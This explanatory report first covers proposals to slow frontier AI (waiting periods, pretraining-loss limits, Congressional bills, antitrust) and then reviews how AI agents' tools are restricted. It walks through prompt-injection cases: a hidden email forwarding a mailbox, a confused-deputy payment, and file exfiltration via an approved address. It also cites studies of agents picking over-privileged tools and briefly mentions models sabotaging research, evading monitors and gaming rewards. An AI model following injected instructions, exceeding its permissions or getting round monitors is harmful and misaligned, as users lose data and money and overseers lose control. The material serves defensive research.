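Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists such speed limits among five principles for a law, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely and will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not take the lead.

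The total delay from the waits depends on how many model generations they apply to. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from some critical level of capability, an assumption he regards as optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of Amodei's year or two.

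Even these totals are probably too high. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Over two weeks, that loss is small if each model is a modest improvement on the last. If progress becomes very fast, each model is a much better researcher than its predecessor, and the wait slows research more. A waiting period therefore slows development most when development is most dangerous, which a fixed share of compute does not do.

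The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for a much longer version, which would bar any model from AI research until nine months after its training ends. The rule should appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly, since it would do little harm if they are right. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. And because companies could sell a model before they could use it in their own research, the public would learn about new abilities earlier than it does now.

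Häggström can hardly find words for Anthropic's 14 days. He uses an image similar to MIRI's, a car in thick fog near a precipice, and thinks the driver should stop. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Tech Trenches complains instead that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the wait takes place. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and has not said that anyone will log which jobs use the new model. The six-week delay is also hard to check because no outsider saw the original date. The blogger accepts that the company probably delayed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its stock market listing papers, where a false statement carries legal risk.

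Records like those Dean and Larsen propose would partly address this objection, since they would show which model each job used, and one supplement to their proposal deals with checking waiting periods. Amodei's answer is to have outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, who could judge where safety work ends. Anthropic and later OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the promise but says it has not fully held up in practice because the companies are also protecting trade secrets. He supports Amodei's principles overall but doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain a company that wants to game them.

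### A limit on pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on a model's pretraining loss "and other measurements". They would promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. One milestone might be developing a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

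A model's pretraining loss on a text is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens (words or pieces of words), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is usually defined as *e* raised to the power of this loss. On that definition, OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is the same as the loss, and GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it gave the correct token a probability of roughly 37% on average (a geometric average). GPT-4, at 0.91, reached 40%, and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics for OpenAI, at about 0.76, reached 47%. All three figures come from a test on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training.

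Those differences look small, but Pachocki links them to large changes in what models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models became very good at mathematics and hacking. Nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be. He wants a limit on loss because a test for a dangerous ability works only if someone has thought of that ability, while loss tends to fall before any new ability appears.

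Better training methods weaken a compute cap, but they would make a company reach a loss limit sooner because they also lower the loss. According to Mowshowitz's post on the plan, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity thought loss was a better measure than compute for this reason. Developers can also monitor the loss during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

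But loss does not measure what happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes this, and Kaplan made it the main point of his 4 December reply, using OpenAI's own models as the example. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Most of the figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the exact losses come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column of the table assumes a limit of 0.89, which neither company has proposed.

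| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | With a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have had the same result. OpenAI had improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which taught them to work through problems at length but barely changed their loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss roughly indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

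Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. His example is convincing for 2024 and early 2025, when most progress came after pretraining and a limit on pretraining loss would have missed nearly everything that mattered. Pretraining loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit set now would catch more, at least until companies responded to it.

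Kaplan expects that developers would respond to limits on pretraining. They could train a smaller model and apply more reinforcement learning to it, and he thinks the result might be just as capable but less safe. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing the task. Anthropic's tests also suggest that models with more pretraining behave better. On its automated measure of misbehaviour, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and the large Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which could account for some of the difference.

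He agrees with Pachocki that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan hopes that more powerful monitoring models will be able to keep up with specific kinds of misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment. A limit on pretraining might therefore produce models that are easier to monitor but behave worse, and the evidence from both companies is too thin to tell which effect would matter more.

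*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train and then advance quickly once it was lifted. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to prevent this. Pachocki's proposal has nothing similar, and the problem would be worse if AI starts producing a large number of discoveries about pretraining in 2027, as he thinks possible.

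Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests on its own texts and splits text into tokens in its own way. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a company that uses them will report a higher average loss per token even if its model is equally good. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text and the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies could report loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of different tokens. They would still need a shared test that no company had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a separate doubt from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

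Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around and urged other companies to publish theirs. Kaplan supports publication but wants the limits based on other measures: a capability score taken after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Under his proposal, auditors inside the companies would check the results, and a waiting period would apply. These limits would be much harder to game than a single number, but also harder to agree on, since companies would have to settle a level for each measure. OpenAI has not yet settled a level for any measure. Pachocki named no first limit, and when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a week later for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, he gave no figure or date either.

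### Permits in Congress, promises at the White House

Companies could abandon any of these limits if a rival did not follow. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would bind them by law. It would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

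That prohibition depends on what a system can do, but the bill also contains a compute limit. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Above that threshold, the EU requires tests and paperwork rather than a pause. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. The pause would be a compute cap in the full sense, with no fixed end date.

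The cap would then become a licensing system. The department would license laboratories and authorise the development of advanced models, and only its secretary could revise the definition of "advanced" through a rolling threshold, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Developers would need further approval to release a model. The department could also order a dangerous system changed, disconnected from the internet or shut down, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

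Under the bill, people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause on the new majority's first day. Moderate Democrats have yet to commit, and President Trump, who rejects a slowdown, could veto the bill.

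In September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman describes it as a commitment to establish standards and best practices for safety, and Amodei says it encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do. The accord currently sets no cap on compute, loss or speed, so companies that sign it can still train whatever models they like. Altman suggested that talks about perplexity could take place under the accord, so it might eventually lead to a limit.

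### Rivals, antitrust and China

Some critics think the companies calling for limits are protecting their position. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's proposed law would put the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods on a newcomer at the frontier as on Anthropic, which had just sold $81 billion of shares. The burden would be much heavier for a laboratory with a fraction of that money. The blogger also contrasts Amodei's November essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. The draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic said two days after the leak that it would revise the provision on state rules, and Amodei's essay favours letting states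 go further than federal law.

The suspicion is fair, though more so for some limits than others. Amodei's law would not affect companies well behind the frontier, so the only newcomers it would burden are those about to catch up. A cap on compute shares would shrink every company's research but leave the largest company ahead, because 15% of a huge stock of chips is far more than 15% of a small one. A common loss limit would work against the leader, which would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up.

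That last case shows why a joint limit raises legal trouble. Antitrust law normally treats agreements between competitors to hold back a better product with suspicion, whatever their motives. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but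 would welcome guidance from regulators.

A promise one company makes alone, such as Anthropic's 14 days, carries much less of this risk, as does a limit that Congress imposes on everyone. Pachocki's common limits fall between the two because they would work only if rivals committed to them together, and the lawsuit gives the rivals' lawyers a reason to be careful about how the companies do that.

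Amodei believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects working at full speed would overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt safe to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian suspects that no lead would seem large enough. The usual ways of widening the lead also include speeding up American AI, even through recursive self-improvement, which the limits are meant to restrain. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to copy and fewer methods to steal.

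## How an AI agent's tools are restricted

A company can limit an AI agent it already runs by taking away some of its tools, even while lawmakers and AI companies argue over limits on future models. The company does not need its rivals to do the same.

### Why tools set the limit

The runtime is the software that carries out a model's requests. If the runtime has no email tool, a request to send an email does nothing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to an ordinary computer. The model is like an untrusted user. Tools are like the system calls that programs use to request files or a network connection, and the runtime is like the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses each call.

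Many developers also write safety rules into the agent's instructions. This is much weaker than having the runtime refuse calls, which doesn't depend on what the model has read. The model processes the written rules along with the rest of its input, so later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted text in the model's input. All four also ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the checks. The researchers think well-known techniques from operating systems would fix many of these weaknesses.

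Taking away an agent's tools does not remove the model's knowledge. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that restricts an agent's tools to suit its task. During testing, someone asked for a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control a computer. The model wrote the commands as plain text, so AgentWarden had no tool call to block, and a person could have copied and run the commands.

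### One task, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a customer's emails. One email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow instructions in either. The company can stop the forwarding at several points.

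Restrictions can start with the list of tools given to the model. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, offers at least 15 tools in every session, including a command line and the ability to start more agents. For summarising, AgentWarden cuts the list to four. It names only those four in the agent's instructions and disables the rest, so the agent cannot call them. If a task only requires finding and reading emails, leaving out the tool for sending them prevents the agent from forwarding any.

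Some tools that appear only to read data can also send it. One of AgentWarden's four tools fetches web pages. An agent could put the customer's account number into the address of a page it requests, which would send the number to the website's owner. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) therefore checks every page request as strictly as an outgoing message.

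The agent's credentials limit what it can do on the mail server. The simplest credential is a permanent key to the mail system, but the server cannot distinguish the agent from a thief using the same key. A token issued under OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, can allow reading without sending, and it can expire. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that ordinary OAuth permissions are not tied to a task, and that permission to read mail usually covers every customer's mail. They favour issuing a narrow credential only when a step needs it. Here that would be a token that covers one customer's messages and expires when the summary is finished.

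The company can also restrict a call's arguments, the details the agent fills in when it uses a tool. A rule might allow the agent to search the mailbox only for messages from this customer. Such rules matter most when the task needs a dangerous tool. If the employee had asked the agent to send the summary to a manager, the agent would need the sending tool, but a rule allowing only the manager's address would still stop the forwarding.

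The runtime can then trim what the mail server returns, for instance by removing card numbers or passing on only the last month's messages, so the agent never receives the rest and cannot leak it.

The risk grows when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which an agent summarising invoices reads hidden text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using the program's authority. To prevent it, a company can limit an agent to passing on permissions it already has, or narrower ones, so that an agent that may only read could not authorise a payment.

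Finally, a person can approve the riskiest steps. Surapani and colleagues propose logging low-risk reads without stopping them, having the service check medium-risk calls, and requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Because a bare "Allow this action?" gives the person too little information, they want the request to show the recipient, the data and the documents that influenced the agent, and to let the person edit or narrow the action. If the requests come too often, people approve them without reading, and some switch them off.

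A check close to the model can take the employee's request into account, but the agent may be able to bypass it. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to a different runtime, they found that the runtime's built-in command line ran commands without passing them through AgentWarden's check. A check at the mail server is much harder to avoid, but the server often receives only a valid credential, with no information about why the agent is requesting the message. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend putting checks in several places.

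### Least privilege, from 1975 to agents

All of these limits apply the principle of least privilege, under which every user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, credits the principle's formal statement to the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. For example, a payroll clerk can see salaries but cannot change the company's website, so a thief who steals the clerk's password can reach only payroll.

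Companies have only roughly applied the principle to people. Setting permissions for each task was impractical, so they gave each role every permission it might need. Noyan observes that many companies now give agents the same standing permissions. An agent that needs a customer database once a month therefore has access to it all the time, including while it reads a stranger's email.

Broad tool access is more dangerous for an agent than for most employees, because text alone can redirect an agent. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents real tools in a test environment called GrantBox and attacked them with prompt injection. The models blocked some direct attacks, but in carefully crafted scenarios 84.8% of attacks succeeded on average. Training can make models refuse more often, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues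 (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, attackers will look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

Least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs, is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and reviewers can compare the list with the code. An agent's task depends on what the user asks for. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on item 745 in a project tracker, it only needs to open that item and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent needs different permissions. The company could wipe the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, but the agent would lose useful context. If the company keeps the memory, untrusted text from the page may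 influence the new permissions. A browser agent also acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project.

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that combines a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and infers relationships that no single source reveals. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) covers groups of agents, where one agent may have no access to sensitive records but be able to approve another agent's access to them. Reviewing permissions one at a time would miss this problem. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, through shared files or direct messages, and judging each agent by what the whole group could do.

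In one respect, the principle is easier to apply to agents. Their tasks arrive as text, so software can read each task and choose permissions for it, which was never practical for human users' tasks.

### How well the restrictions work

Noyan tested this idea on an imaginary company with six departments. Each of 600 tasks was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan gave each permission one to three points for its risk, for a total of 31 points, and measured the share of points each method removed compared with granting every permission. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9%. Adding a small language model trained to predict the permissions each task needed raised that to 84.4%.

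The small model withheld a needed permission in 23 of the 100 tasks that Noyan had kept aside for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, did so in only 11% of tasks, but it gave 42% of tasks more access than they needed, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it grants. No version met both conditions. The 84.4% score counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan simulated no attacks, so the figure describes how much an attacker could reach, not how many attacks would fail.

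Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden by giving an OpenClaw agent 400 ordinary tasks and 100 hostile ones. None of the hostile tasks succeeded. AgentWarden blocked 38 of them, the model itself refused 54, and the other eight produced no dangerous tool call, so the restrictions prevented at most 38 attacks. AgentWarden also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Its fixed rules took a ten-thousandth of a second per call, but the language model that judged less obvious calls took about two seconds. A component meant to learn the best set of tools for each kind of task offered the same single tool for all of them, so AgentWarden used handwritten lists instead.

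AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without it and 88.9% with it. The agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks with AgentWarden, one percentage point fewer than without it. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive through the text that tools return, while AgentWarden checks the calls the agent makes to them. That explanation seems incomplete, because the attacker still needs the agent to call a tool before any money or data moves. AgentWarden's rules mainly target plainly dangerous tools such as the command line, and the AgentDojo attacks probably succeeded because they use ordinary ones such as email.

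Shavit's system also checks only tool calls, and it stopped most attacks in the same benchmark. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the user's request and the full list of tools to write a plan. The plan names the tools the task needs, limits some arguments and sometimes fixes the order of steps. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, which takes a few millionths of a second. Hidden text in an email cannot change the plan, because the model writes it before the agent opens the email.

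Shavit applied the checks to recorded runs of an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 76 tasks. The table shows how many attacks would have reached a harmful step and how often the checks would have interrupted legitimate work. A flagged call could go to a reviewer, while a blocked call would fail. The third column includes the tasks in the fourth.

| What the system checks | Attacks that get through | Legitimate tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call |
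|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, but the agent may freely read the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

A simple list of permitted tools gives most of the protection. Fixing the order of steps stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of tasks with a blocked call. The last row is the best compromise. Letting the agent read the user's own calendar or mail without checks does not weaken security in this test, because an attack causes harm only when the agent writes or sends something. Even then, about one task in six would have a call flagged for review but none blocked. Shavit tried having a second model do that review, showing it the request and the calls but none of the text the agent had read. The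 model let through none of the harmful calls and about a quarter of the legitimate ones, taking about 3.6 seconds each time. After that review, 21% of legitimate tasks still had a flagged or blocked call.

Replaying old recordings overstates the protection, because a live agent might find another route after a block. It may also overstate how many tasks the restriction prevents, since a live agent might finish the task some other way. AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, held attack success to 6.5% in live runs without reducing the number of tasks completed. *Progent* (2025), which describes a system of rules on tool arguments, is less favourable to such filters because they must allow or forbid a whole tool, and so either obstruct the user or let the attack through. With Progent's rules, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% while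 the agent remained about as useful. Argument rules seem worth having when the same tool serves both the task and the attacker, as in the email example.

Newer models may need less of this protection against familiar attacks. When Shavit ran the same attack live on GPT-5.2, the model ignored the hidden instructions in all 20 attempts, so there was nothing for the checks to stop. Zhang and colleagues' success rate of 84.8% suggests that more careful attacks still work. Shavit did not try attacks designed to get around the checks, which real attackers would use once the defence became common. The tests also provide little evidence about the burden on users. Surapani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed way to measure these systems. They want future tests to count wrongful refusals, delay and the effort approvals require, as well as attacks stopped.

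### Who asks for these limits

Governments and expert groups broadly agree on least privilege for agents, but nearly all of them offer it as advice. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents makes least privilege the first of its ten principles and treats it as a baseline security requirement, but acknowledges that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

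The companion report recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task, that the organisation using the agent decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network. This division of work matters for open-source agents such as OpenClaw because people run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot enforce any restrictions.

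Singapore has gone furthest in writing tool restrictions into a national framework. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. The government launched the framework at Davos in January 2026, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls it the first of its kind. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has recommended that deployers enforce least privilege and never let an agent run with administrator rights, Bengio and colleagues report. In the United States, the National Institute of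 Standards and Technology has worked on different levels of trust for different agent settings.

The strictest official advice comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), they tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies would consider customer emails sensitive, so a cautious reader might conclude that the summarising agent should not exist. In one scenario in the guidance, an agent handles purchasing and has wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits all the agent's permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because the trusted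 agent made every change.

Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both files and the network, because an attacker who controls the agent could use whichever is unrestricted to get around the limit on the other. OpenAI's guidance on agents would rule out some actions entirely and require a person's approval for others.

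Most of this guidance sorts actions by risk, but a company can also sort users and reserve the most dangerous tools for those it trusts. AgentWarden rates each customer account from 0 to 5 and offers the command line only to accounts rated 4 or higher. It doesn't let agents start other agents at any rating.

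## Why tool restrictions loosen in use

A company that starts an agent with only the tools it needs soon comes under pressure to add more. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. That access is now routine and makes Anthropic's developers more productive. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, although each extension of access increases the damage a failure could do. It accepted the trade because the drawbacks of withholding access had also grown.

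### Tasks change faster than permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. The user asks for a summary of one repository's open issues, which takes two read-only tools. One common kind of access key gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower key would be safer, but the user would need a new one as soon as a task involved changing code or opening another repository, and would probably end up issuing a broad one.

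Excess access tends to stay in place because people rarely use it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. The number of tools available to connect is growing too. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions.

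### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on the developer's own computer and originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to the requests, a pattern it calls approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of the requests. The approval rate later reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

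A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even an automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews from OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers had less to lose in a practice environment, so they may have refused less often than they would on their own projects, but the decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting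 work, so they can still be attentive when a question seems worth their time.

Some users let AI tools act without asking permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule allowing certain commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product 750 times did so in more than 40%.

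Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have changed how they supervise, watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Anthropic also concedes that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and several agents work at once. Among outside companies that build on its models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise.

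Claude Code's default setting changed to match users' habits. Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action in place of the user, as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to everyone on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. A member of the Claude Code team said of the old system, in a conversation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

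Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make the change. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, though those keen to adopt it may already have been more productive.

### One general tool can replace many forbidden ones

Only a few Claude Code users with standing rules allow every command, but far more (43% of all active command-line users) allow any command that runs a programming language such as Python. Anthropic treats the two rules as practically equivalent because a Python program can delete files, read stored passwords or contact other computers. Blocking the command for deleting files would therefore give a user with the second rule almost no protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written the same kind of permissive rule for Codex.

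Internet access creates a similar problem. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to a stranger's account on that service. The network check worked as designed and let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and changed the check to accept only requests that carry the credential of the user's own session.

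### Agents often choose the stronger tool

Broad access would matter less if agents didn't use the extra power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they use it with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that can all do the job. In one task, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. Three of the tools use the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three have far more power than the task needs, and one of them writes directly to the database. The ordinary tools return a temporary error on the first attempt, such as a server that is down for maintenance, but work on the second.

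Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks without first trying every ordinary tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%, and the small model Qwen3-8B in 64.9%. Tool errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. All eleven models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better.

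Ordinary safety training did not help much. It raised one Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 21.6% to 85.8%, but afterward the model picked needlessly powerful tools in 60.7% of tasks, up from 50.4%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing modest tools for legitimate ones seem to be separate skills. When Yang and colleagues trained models specifically to prefer the weaker tool, Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

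In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried an easier remedy on the same tasks, adding a privilege label such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10" to each tool's description. On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the agent turned to a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce the rate on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

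Much of the improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. Many agents now tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got a temporary error each time, and then used a powerful tool anyway. The benchmark does not count this as a failure, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. A stricter measure is how many tasks the agent finished without using a powerful tool. The table gives this number for six of the eight models, with labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege and retry tools of the same level first, and with both.

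| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

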